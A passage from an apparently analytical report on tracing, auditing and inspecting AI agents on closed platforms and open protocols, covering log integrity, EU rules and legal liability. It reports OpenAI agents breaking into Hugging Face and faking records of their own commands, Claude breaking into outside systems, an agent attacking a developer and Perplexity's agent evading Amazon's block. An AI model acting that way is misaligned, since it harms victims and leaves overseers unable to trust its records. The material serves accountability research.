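Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026 and quickly attracted attention for the conversations its members seemed to be having. It looks like an open community, since agents from anywhere could join. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Wiz researchers examined the site at the end of January and found within minutes that anyone could read and change its entire database. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, discovered the same fault independently.

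The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how many agents someone could register or check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with a simple web request. Shambaugh cited an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as agents produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, though he noted that some of them may have been prompting real agents.

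Moltbook's records could connect an agent to its owner's email address or X account. The exposed database made this trace less reliable, because it contained the secret key each agent used to log in. Anyone who copied a key could post as that agent, and outsiders could rewrite existing posts without a key. According to Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one (Fortune, 2026). Rathbun's operator recalled that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. If something it read there affected its later behaviour, an investigator would struggle to establish who wrote it.

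Moltbook was more like a closed platform than an open protocol, judged by the five powers set out earlier. One company admitted agents, issued their keys, carried and stored their posts, and could delete them. It did not run the agents, which operated from their owners' machines or accounts. It also controlled admission so loosely that members were about as hard to identify as strangers on an open network. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence against open protocols, and better evidence that having a single owner doesn't guarantee reliable identities.

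Central control made the repair quick. Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the team fixed the last vulnerability at 01:00 the next day. On an open network, every operator with the same fault would have had to fix its own copy. But the repair could not show which posts, if any, outsiders had altered beforehand.

### The limits of four cases

These cases include only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publicise, and the chance of that differs between the two arrangements, so they are not a representative sample. In a hypothetical example, closed platforms and self-hosted agents each cause 1,000 incidents. The platforms' owners notice 600 of theirs and publish six, while victims of the self-hosted agents notice 100 and publish 30. The public record would then contain five times as many incidents from self-hosted agents, even though both caused the same number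 and the platforms' owners noticed six times as many.

Providers also choose what to report about themselves. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the agents' activity but did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which were described in the later technical report. That report followed a public notice from the victim, and if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, there might have been no outside party to prompt a fuller account. Anthropic's espionage report has had no comparable check against another company's records.

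The investigations also differed in resources. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days, while Shambaugh had a spreadsheet and help from readers. He might have found the operator with METR's budget and a court order. OpenAI also identified itself, while the spies and anonymous experimenters in other cases had reasons not to. None of the four cases involved a chain of agents from different companies passing work to each other over A2A, where missing identifiers should cause the most trouble.

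The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, is a step towards a wider comparison. Its entry on *MJ Rathbun* links six reports and lists the operator and underlying model as unidentified. Anyone can submit a report, which broadens the collection but favours incidents that attract attention. More importantly, calculating incident rates requires knowing how many agents were running, or how many tasks they completed, in each arrangement. Nobody appears to have published such rates.

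More consistent investigations would at least make cases easier to compare. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent researchers to establish after each serious incident which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether agents concealed their actions or worked together. To assess traceability, investigators would also need to record whether they found the operator, how long that took and which organisations supplied the evidence. The table applies those questions to the four cases.

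| Case | Who noticed | Time taken | Records used | Responsible party named? | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed the break-in; OpenAI had earlier alerts about its agents | Nine days from the start of the break-in to the link with OpenAI | Both companies' logs, then OpenAI's transcripts and the agents' message board | Yes, OpenAI named itself | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI everywhere |
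| Espionage through Claude | Anthropic | Ten days to map the campaign after detection; start date unpublished | Anthropic's records of Claude use | A state-sponsored group under a label, but no person or unit | Anthropic for Claude; victims for their own systems |
| MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh | Shambaugh, from the agent's own link | About six days until the operator came forward | Public GitHub activity and the operator's unverified account | No, the operator stayed anonymous | The operator; GitHub and model providers for their own services |
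| Moltbook's exposed database | Wiz and, separately, Jameson O'Reilly | Minutes to find the fault; about three hours from first contact to the last fix | Moltbook's database | The site, yes; the author of a given post, not reliably | Moltbook for the site; owners for their agents |

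## Whether the records are complete and unaltered

Some of the OpenAI agents in METR's investigation faked records of their own commands. So an investigator can trace an action to the right agent and still be misled about what it did. An audit needs records detailed enough to reconstruct events, and some assurance that nobody has changed them.

### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor's verdict has to contain: the action, its circumstances, whether it broke a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from tampering. Each depends on a different property of the records. The purchase of the counterfeit brake pads can illustrate all five.

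Action recoverability is whether an auditor can reconstruct each action that matters, such as a tool call or a payment. Suppose the agent made ten tool calls and the auditor needs five facts about each: the tool, the search terms, the result, the time and the caller. A log that lists all ten calls but records only the tool's name for each has a coverage rate of 10/10 and a fidelity of 1/5. A closed platform runs both the agent and the marketplace, so it can record all five facts itself. When the task crosses organisations, the assistant company can log what it sent and received, but not what the seller's agent did in between.

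The second property, lifecycle coverage, is whether the log includes the failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers around an action. Perhaps the agent first tried to order pads for £75, a spending check stopped it, and the driver approved a second order for £54. If the log contains only the second order, an auditor can't tell whether it was a routine purchase or an attempt to get round the check. A closed platform can log the whole sequence if its engineers choose to. In the open version, the seller's own retries and approvals stay in the seller's systems. Gaps are also hard to notice, because a log without an approval looks the same whether nobody approved the order or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but treat this as an open problem.

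Policy checkability is whether an auditor can tell from the records if the agent broke a rule. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a fact the log never records, no number of entries will be enough to check it. For example, an auditor can't use a log with no field for approvals to check that the driver approved every order over £50. On a closed platform, the company that designs the log therefore also determines which rules anyone can check later. In the open version, one rule may depend on several logs. To check that no seller received the driver's address before the payment cleared, an auditor needs both the seller's log and the payment firm's. The method covers only rules that a machine can check, so it couldn't be used to determine whether the agent took enough care to avoid counterfeits.

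Responsibility for an agent's action can be assigned only if the records preserve the chain from the software that acted back to the user. This chain is most likely to break at handovers between organisations.

All of this is of little use if someone could have rewritten the log, which is why Nian and colleagues treat evidence integrity as the foundation of the other four. They rank protection on four levels: none, an append-only log whose entries nobody can delete or reorder, a hash chain, and digital signatures that outsiders can check. Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed made tampering detectable. A closed platform can protect all its logs in the same way, but the protection depends on one company. In an open chain, the payment firm may protect its log well while the seller doesn't protect its own at all.

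The paper formally defines a system as auditable for a given set of rules when every measure reaches a threshold chosen for that deployment. It gives no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so two auditors could apply the definition to the same system and disagree.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding other data with the same fingerprint should be practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous entry's fingerprint. The table shows a closed platform's log of the brake-pad order, with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones are much longer).

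| Entry | Content | Input to the hash function | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, agent searches for brake pads | Entry 1 | 9c41 |
| 2 | 14:03, agent reads a listing for "genuine" pads at £54 | Entry 2 and 9c41 | e07b |
| 3 | 14:04, agent places the order | Entry 3 and e07b | 52da |

After the crash, an employee removes the word "genuine" from entry 2 to protect the platform from a claim. The altered entry produces a new fingerprint, say 1f66. If the employee leaves e07b in place, entry 2 no longer matches its fingerprint. If the employee replaces e07b with 1f66, entry 3 no longer matches its fingerprint, 52da, which was calculated using e07b. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch either way.

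But the employee can also recalculate entry 3, which gives, say, b830 and makes the chain consistent again. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and requires no secret, so if the company holds the only copy, an auditor can't tell the new chain from the original. Signatures don't solve this on their own, because a company that controls the signing key can sign the new chain too.

The platform can solve this by giving someone else a checkpoint. If it sends 52da to an independent insurer at 14:05, a rewritten chain that ends in b830 will not match. The insurer learns almost nothing about the purchase from the fingerprint, so the platform doesn't have to disclose the log. But a checkpoint can't show that the entries were accurate when the platform sent it. If the platform sends one every hour, an employee has up to an hour to rewrite a new entry without detection.

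A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent also read a warning about counterfeits at 14:03 and the software never recorded it, the three entries still form a valid chain. Outside researchers have found gaps in a developer's monitoring of its own agents, so even a company that runs the whole system may have incomplete records.

Altered records are easier to detect when a task is spread over several organisations. When an AI assistant places an order, for example, the company that runs the assistant, the seller and the payment firm each keep their own record of it, so none of them can rewrite its log without risking a contradiction with the others. On a closed platform, somebody has to arrange for an outside copy to make the same comparison possible.

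### Tests of logging and recovery

Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three tools that members of the group built. The first, Agent Audit, scans code without running it. It reported 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, one of the agent's tools accepted input from the model without checking it.

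These are security flaws rather than missing logs, but the researchers reason that a system which fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, though the count is a rough guide at best. Only 134 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier, and when a later version scanned OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. One of the OpenClaw findings is directly relevant to evidence. An add-on contained instructions for the agent to edit a memory file that influences its behaviour in later sessions, so an attacker could change the agent's behaviour unnoticed in the same way.

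The second tool, Aegis, addresses the objection that thorough logging is too slow. It intercepts each of the model's tool requests before other software carries it out, checks the request against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive requests, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Models typically take between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. The attack set is too small to support much of a conclusion about security, but the timings are good evidence that actions can be recorded without slowing agents noticeably. Aegis's records identify the software that acted, but not the full chain of delegation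 behind it.

The third tool is for cases where the logs are missing. Implicit execution tracing uses secret keys to slightly bias each agent's choice of words, so an auditor with the keys can work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a test on damaged records with every agent identifier removed, it scored only 21.5 to 24.5% on agent-level attribution, though the methods it was compared with scored at most 4.2%. The experiments did not include an attacker trying to erase the signal.

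This kind of recovery also works only if the signal was added beforehand. In an open chain, every organisation whose agent writes text would have to add it, and somebody would have to hold the keys. Even then, an auditor could identify who wrote a message but could not recover, for instance, an approval that left no trace.

We can't use these results to rank closed platforms against open protocols, because the researchers tested no closed platform. All their evidence comes from open-source projects, whose code outsiders can scan. A commercial platform might have much better or much worse logs. A company could also run open-source agents inside a closed platform. The researchers also haven't fully audited any system yet.

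### Joining logs from several organisations

Nian and colleagues list reaching a joint verdict when each organisation holds only part of the trace as an unsolved problem. The simplest aid would be a shared task identifier that one agent creates, every other agent passes on, and every organisation stores. If the parts catalogue drops the identifier, the investigator has to go back to matching records by time and amount. Identifiers also disappear when someone copies an agent's output into an email or a support ticket.

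Matching records by time works only if the clocks agree. Suppose the payment firm's log shows that the driver's payment cleared at 14:04:20, and the seller's log shows that his address arrived at 14:04:05. The seller seems to have received the address 15 seconds before the payment cleared. But if the seller's clock is 30 seconds slow, the address arrived 15 seconds after the payment cleared, and nobody broke the rule.

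An investigator can estimate the difference between two companies' clocks from messages that both logged. Say the assistant company's log shows a question leaving for the seller at 14:03:10 and the answer arriving at 14:03:12. The seller's log shows the question arriving at 14:02:40 and the answer leaving at 14:02:41. The question can't have arrived before it left, so the seller's clock is at least 30 seconds behind the assistant company's. The same is true of the answer, so the difference is at most 31 seconds. The investigator would have to do the same for the payment firm's clock, and would need to know that both logs describe the same messages.

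Differences in format, such as prices in pence in one log and pounds in another, are often easy to fix. Logs are harder to reconcile when one company makes a single entry for the whole purchase and another makes an entry for every message. Converting the logs can't supply a detail that one company didn't record.

Retention periods matter most when harm takes a long time to appear. If the brakes fail four months after the purchase and the catalogue deletes its logs after 30 days, the search results are gone before anyone knows to investigate. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, examined Agentverse, a service that hosts agents and connects them through open protocols. In early 2026 it had more than 36,000 registered agents, but it kept only recent logs and offered no way to search them. An audit of agents on an open network can therefore depend on one host's limited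 records.

Organisations also have reasons to withhold logs, such as protecting trade secrets and their customers' privacy, and data-protection law may limit what they can keep. Nian and colleagues suggest using redaction, encryption or fingerprints instead of the original data. By sharing a fingerprint on the day of an order, a seller could commit to its record and reveal the contents only if a dispute arose. The researchers do not establish which of these methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

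A closed platform can avoid most of these difficulties within its own systems because one company sets the identifiers, clocks, formats and retention periods. This is probably its strongest advantage in auditing.

### Standards for agent telemetry

Telemetry is the data that software reports about its own activity. The main shared format for agent telemetry comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. The format's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Spans with the same trace identifier form a tree that shows which operation started which. In principle, the assistant company, the catalogue and the seller could all pass on the same trace identifier, which would let an investigator combine their spans into a single history.

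The format covers details such as which model the agent called and how many tokens went in and out. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the full content of prompts, tool calls and results is included only if the developer opts in. Leaving this content out by default helps privacy, but the log may then show that the agent contacted a seller without showing what the seller promised.

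The format is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists its status as "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. In the spring, the research firm Forrester noted in *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) that the format had no standard way to carry an agent's identity from one system to the next, or to link spans from the different systems that coordinate agents. Both omissions matter for open chains. For now, the format is more useful for reconstructing events inside one organisation than across several.

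### The EU's record-keeping rules

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that buys brake pads probably wouldn't. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

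The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the people and organisations that use a system for more than private purposes, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*.

An employer that uses a recruitment agent on a closed platform may control few of the logs, which leaves most of the record-keeping to the provider. If the agent works across several organisations, the employer doesn't have to keep logs that only the others control. An ordinary database that the agent consults isn't a high-risk AI system, so Article 12 doesn't require it to log anything. Someone who runs an agent at home for private purposes is not a deployer.

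Article 12 does not mention hash chains, outside checkpoints or shared task identifiers. Technical standards may add some of this detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from Europe's standards bodies, has sections on which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, how long to keep them, and privacy. It draws on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Neither document was final on 5 June 2026, as Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture*.

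The delay in preparing standards was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, the first of which had been due in August 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems with uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.
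- 2 August 2030 for providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if the systems were in use before the rules applied.

Other systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A private employer's recruitment agent released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the logging rules indefinitely. Providers update agents often, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

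## What outsiders are allowed to inspect

The EU's record-keeping rules make some companies keep logs, but they don't let a journalist or a university researcher read them. What outsiders can learn about an agent depends on which of four things they can inspect. For the seller's agent in the brake-pad case, these are:

- The specification, which is the published text of A2A.
- The code, which is the software the seller runs, including its standing instructions to the model. If the seller told the agent to call every part "genuine", the instruction is here.
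- The behaviour of the running agent. A tester could order a set of pads and see what the agent promises and what arrives.
- The records of actual use, such as the messages the agent sent to this driver and the list of everyone else who bought the pads.

An open protocol guarantees outsiders access only to its specification. This access is useful. For example, anyone can read in MCP's specification that the protocol can't enforce its own rule on user consent, a weakness that affects every product that uses MCP. But neither MCP nor A2A requires operators to publish their code, let outsiders test their systems or open their logs.

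### The argument from outside scrutiny

A common argument for openness is that a system gets better supervision when more people can look at it. The argument needs three premises:

1. Outsiders can see the parts of the system that matter.
2. Enough of them have the skill and the motive to look.
3. Their findings lead to correction.

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) make a version of this case for MCP in *Protocols and Power*, arguing that open protocols keep AI markets "interoperable, decentralized, and transparent". In their view, laws added to an existing market are slow and easy to bypass, whereas a protocol can make disclosure automatic and enforcement continuous. The AI Disclosures Project (2025), which O'Reilly and Strauss lead, had already described every networking protocol as a system of disclosures.

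Those disclosures go to the parties that connect. A parts catalogue has to describe its tools to an agent that calls it, but it doesn't have to tell a researcher how often it recommends counterfeits. *Protocols and Power* is mainly about competition, and disclosure between the parties may be enough for that purpose. If any application can reach any service, users can switch applications without losing their data.

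Even there, Moure and colleagues see two limits. Services such as Slack choose what data to expose, and AI applications choose whether to share the histories and memories they have built up. In August 2025, OpenAI offered outside developers no way to fetch a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent. Part of the brief's proposed remedy is legally mandated access, modelled on open banking. EU law makes banks share account data with licensed firms at the customer's request. A similar right would help a driver who wants an expert to examine his agent's history, but not a researcher who needs the histories of 10,000 drivers.

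*MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) warns that protocols like MCP may just move bottlenecks elsewhere. It recommends that widely used servers disclose their usage, the requests they refuse, their rate limits and the other services they depend on, which is closer to what an overseer would want. Somebody would have to require these disclosures, because a server can comply fully with MCP without publishing any of them.

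The premise about skill and motive holds for some systems but not others. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers. The code was public and much of the web relied on it, yet the flaw went unreported for about two years, until April 2014. Popular agent software does attract attention. Researchers have scanned open-source agents for security flaws. Wiz, the security company that found Moltbook's exposed database, benefits from publicising such discoveries. Inspecting a seller's agent with 200 customers offers no comparable reward, even though that agent may be selling counterfeit brake pads.

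OpenSSL is open source, so anyone could check the repair its developers released on the day Heartbleed became public, but each affected website then had to install it. On a closed platform, outsiders usually have to trust the owner's claim that a repair is complete, and if the owner chooses not to fix a fault, they may be unable to fix it themselves.

### Public posts on Bluesky and Mastodon

The best evidence for outside scrutiny comes from social networks whose protocols make records of use public. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which keeps each user's posts, likes and follows in a repository that anyone can read. A relay combines these repositories into a continuous stream called the firehose. Researchers can connect to it without applying for access, paying a fee or signing a contract.

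Mastodon consists of thousands of separately run servers, many of which let anyone read their public posts. In 2023, David Thiel and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory scanned about 325,000 posts from large servers over two days and found 112 matches with known images of child sexual abuse. They didn't need a platform's permission. But no company could remove such images from the whole network, so removal depended on each server's operator. Operators can also close their public timelines to outsiders, which would leave gaps in a later study.

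Public records can be used in ways that the people in them don't want. In November 2024, a Hugging Face employee published a dataset of one million public Bluesky posts for machine-learning research, then withdrew it after users objected. Many of the people who wrote the posts had not expected them to end up in a dataset.

Even the firehose omits private messages and doesn't show which posts appeared on whose screen, so researchers can study what people published more easily than what they saw. Outsiders can see much less of what agents do, because MCP and A2A have no firehose and an MCP call travels only between the two systems involved. Few users would want a firehose for agents, since a call may contain a home address or a medical question, whereas people write most Bluesky posts for the public. The Bluesky example therefore supports public records for agents that post in public, like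 MJ Rathbun on GitHub, more than for agents that shop or book appointments.

### Compulsory inspection under the Digital Services Act

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act gives outsiders some rights to inspect closed platforms. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Facebook, TikTok and X are among them.

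Each of these services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service meets its duties under the Act, such as handling reports of illegal content, explaining how it recommends posts and assessing the risks it creates for society. The company must give the auditor access to its premises and relevant data. The verdict is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must publish the audit report but may remove confidential information first.

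The first reports appeared in late November 2024 and covered roughly the first year of the new duties. Most of the auditors were large accounting firms, but X hired FTI Consulting. The auditors could check whether a complaints form existed more easily than whether a company had properly assessed its effect on elections, because there was no settled standard for that assessment. The companies chose and paid their auditors, though the Act limits the other business an auditor can do with a client. Outsiders can read the auditor's conclusions in a published audit, but they can't use it to repeat the work.

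Researchers have a separate right to data. Platforms must give eligible researchers prompt access to data that is already public on the service. A national regulator can also vet researchers and require the platform to give them unpublished data for studying risks to society. The detailed rules for unpublished data took effect on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the first platforms came under the Act.

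Access to public data was slow too. The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Act. It found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, such as by scraping (copying pages automatically), and that its application process created unnecessary barriers. The fine also covered X's paid blue ticks, which misled users about which accounts X had verified, and faults in its public library of advertisements. In October 2025, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results.

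Bluesky gives anyone much the same kind of data that researchers struggled for years to get from X. The Digital Services Act also covers unpublished data that Bluesky's firehose doesn't contain, such as how a platform's recommendations work. But an agent product with 45 million users comes under the Act's data-access duties only if it also counts as an online platform or search engine.

### What agent companies publish

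Where the law doesn't require disclosure, outsiders depend on what companies volunteer. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues measured what companies disclosed about 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025. They chose the agents from 95 candidates, selecting products that could carry out general tasks with limited supervision and that met a test of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. They searched public documents and demonstrations for 45 pieces of information about each product, but did not test the agents' behaviour. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and developers sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

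More than half of the safety entries, 135 out of 240, were blank, compared with about a sixth of all entries.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools (12) | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents (5) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents (13) | 69 of 104 (66%) |

For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23, no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had a safety document that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. A blank entry doesn't prove a company did no testing. One of the eight safety entries is for known incidents, where a blank may just mean that nobody has reported one.

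Developers published none of the product's code for 23 of the 30 agents in the Index, although 20 of the 30 supported MCP. Adopting an open protocol evidently doesn't lead companies to open the product behind it. For the other seven agents, developers published the framework that surrounds the model. Most agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and reading an open framework doesn't show how a closed model will respond.

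Agents with open code don't always have more safety disclosure than closed ones. Claude Code, a closed product, was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries. OpenAI's Codex, whose framework is open, was one of three agents with documented third-party testing, and the other two were the closed Claude and ChatGPT assistants. Large AI companies disclosed the most, perhaps because they have more staff for the work and face more public pressure. The Index predates the surge of interest in OpenClaw, so it gives little guidance on agents that people host themselves.

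Users can inspect some records of their agents' activity. Ten of the 30 agents showed a detailed trace of their actions and their visible reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. A shop dealing with an agent may have less information, since six agents identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

Outsiders can test many closed agents by opening an account and giving them tasks, if the terms of service allow it. They can test a stranger's A2A agent in a similar way if it accepts their requests. With open-source software, they can also run their own copy as often as they like. With any of these methods, the agent that made a particular sale may have had different instructions or a different model version from the one tested. A dishonest seller could also program its agent to treat suspected testers honestly.

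### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, whose researchers examined OpenAI's transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in, has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments, which Anthropic publishes with some passages removed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August 2026 report. The reviewers could check Anthropic's reasoning but not the transcripts and monitoring systems it relied on.

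Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report could therefore have been too reassured.

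Anthropic had the right to veto that review or remove parts of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during publication. Newer terms give METR more access and more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October. Its six members can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require them to remove sensitive information.

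Anthropic used that power heavily in the first results, which METR published on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

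METR therefore saw far more than Jurkovic and colleagues had, but could publish less of its best evidence, partly because details of how a company speeds up its research are unusually valuable to competitors. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such judgement while the science is so young. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't check a company's claim against an agreed standard. If the evidence is public, other researchers can dispute the method as well as the conclusion. Anthropic has responded to demands for full publication by saying that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

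Private access has still led to corrections. METR (2026) judged a conclusion in Anthropic's February risk report inadequately supported, and in May it expected the company to revise the public version. Preparing material for METR also led Anthropic to correct one of its own disclosures. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling the material, staff happened to find a set of transcripts the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

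All this access depends on a company's invitation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but a company that declines can keep its evidence private unless a law requires disclosure.

### Access by default and access by right

The table shows what an outsider with no special status can normally inspect, and where the outsider needs permission or a legal right.

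| Object | Closed platform | Agents on an open protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Only what the owner publishes | Open to everyone |
| Code | Needs the owner's permission or a legal right | Open if the operator has published it; otherwise as on a closed platform |
| Behaviour of a running agent | Any customer can test it, within the terms of service | Anyone the agent accepts can test it; anyone can run a copy if the code is open |
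| Records of actual use | Users may see their own; other people's need the owner's permission or a legal right | The same, but from each operator separately, unless the network makes its records public |

An open protocol gives outsiders hardly any advantage by default in getting records of actual use, which investigators usually need most. A legal right to those records is also easier to enforce against a closed platform, because one company holds them and a regulator can fine it for refusing. The Digital Services Act took this approach, and its size threshold spares small firms the cost of audits. The same threshold might exempt all six organisations that held records of the brake-pad order.

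## Who is legally responsible when an agent causes harm

Complete logs can show what an agent did, but they don't settle who has to pay for it. Suppose a woman in Dublin asks her agent to compare made-to-measure sofas but not to buy anything without her approval, and it orders one for €1,900. EU law lets consumers cancel most online orders within 14 days, but not orders for goods made to their specifications, so she can't use that right to return the sofa.

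Causing a harm, being at fault for it and being liable for it are separate things. Several parties helped cause this order, including the woman herself, who had saved her payment details in the assistant. Perhaps only the assistant's maker was at fault, because its engineers knew that the confirmation step sometimes failed and released the product anyway. The law could still make a different company liable, meaning that it has to pay. For example, EU payment law generally requires a payment firm to refund a payment its customer didn't authorise, even if the firm did nothing wrong. A careless company can also escape liability if nobody can prove that its carelessness caused the loss.

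### Routes to a defendant

To win a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her loss. Almost anyone in the chain can be negligent: a user who gives an agent unlimited access to a joint bank account, an operator who switches off its spending limit, a provider that ignores a known fault, a tool supplier whose tool charges cards twice, or a shop that ships a suspiciously large order without querying it. But English and American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so the claim is better suited to physical damage, such as a crashed car, than to an unwanted purchase.

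Under product liability, the maker of a defective product that injures someone may have to pay, however careful it was. This would tend to make the provider liable, and perhaps the tool supplier, rather than the user. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Florida's suit over ChatGPT tests the question by claiming strict liability (liability without fault) as well as negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

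The law also makes people answer for those who act on their behalf. A contract that a purchasing manager signs within her authority binds her employer, and employers usually pay for harm that their staff do at work. Lawyers call the manager an agent, but an AI agent can't be one in this sense because it is not a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so those people are often still responsible for what the programs do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. Under this approach, the responsible party is likely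 to be whoever put the agent to work, which may be the operator, a business that uses an agent to serve customers, or a user who sends one shopping.

Under contract law, a party is responsible for keeping the promises it made. The woman in Dublin has agreements with the assistant company and the payment firm, and the shop will say she has one with it too. She probably has none with the company that supplies the model. A contract claim often doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it covers only what the company promised, and the company usually wrote the terms.

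### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known American case about responsibility for an agent's actions is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, which involves no injury. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon objected that the Assistant did not identify itself. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded it. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

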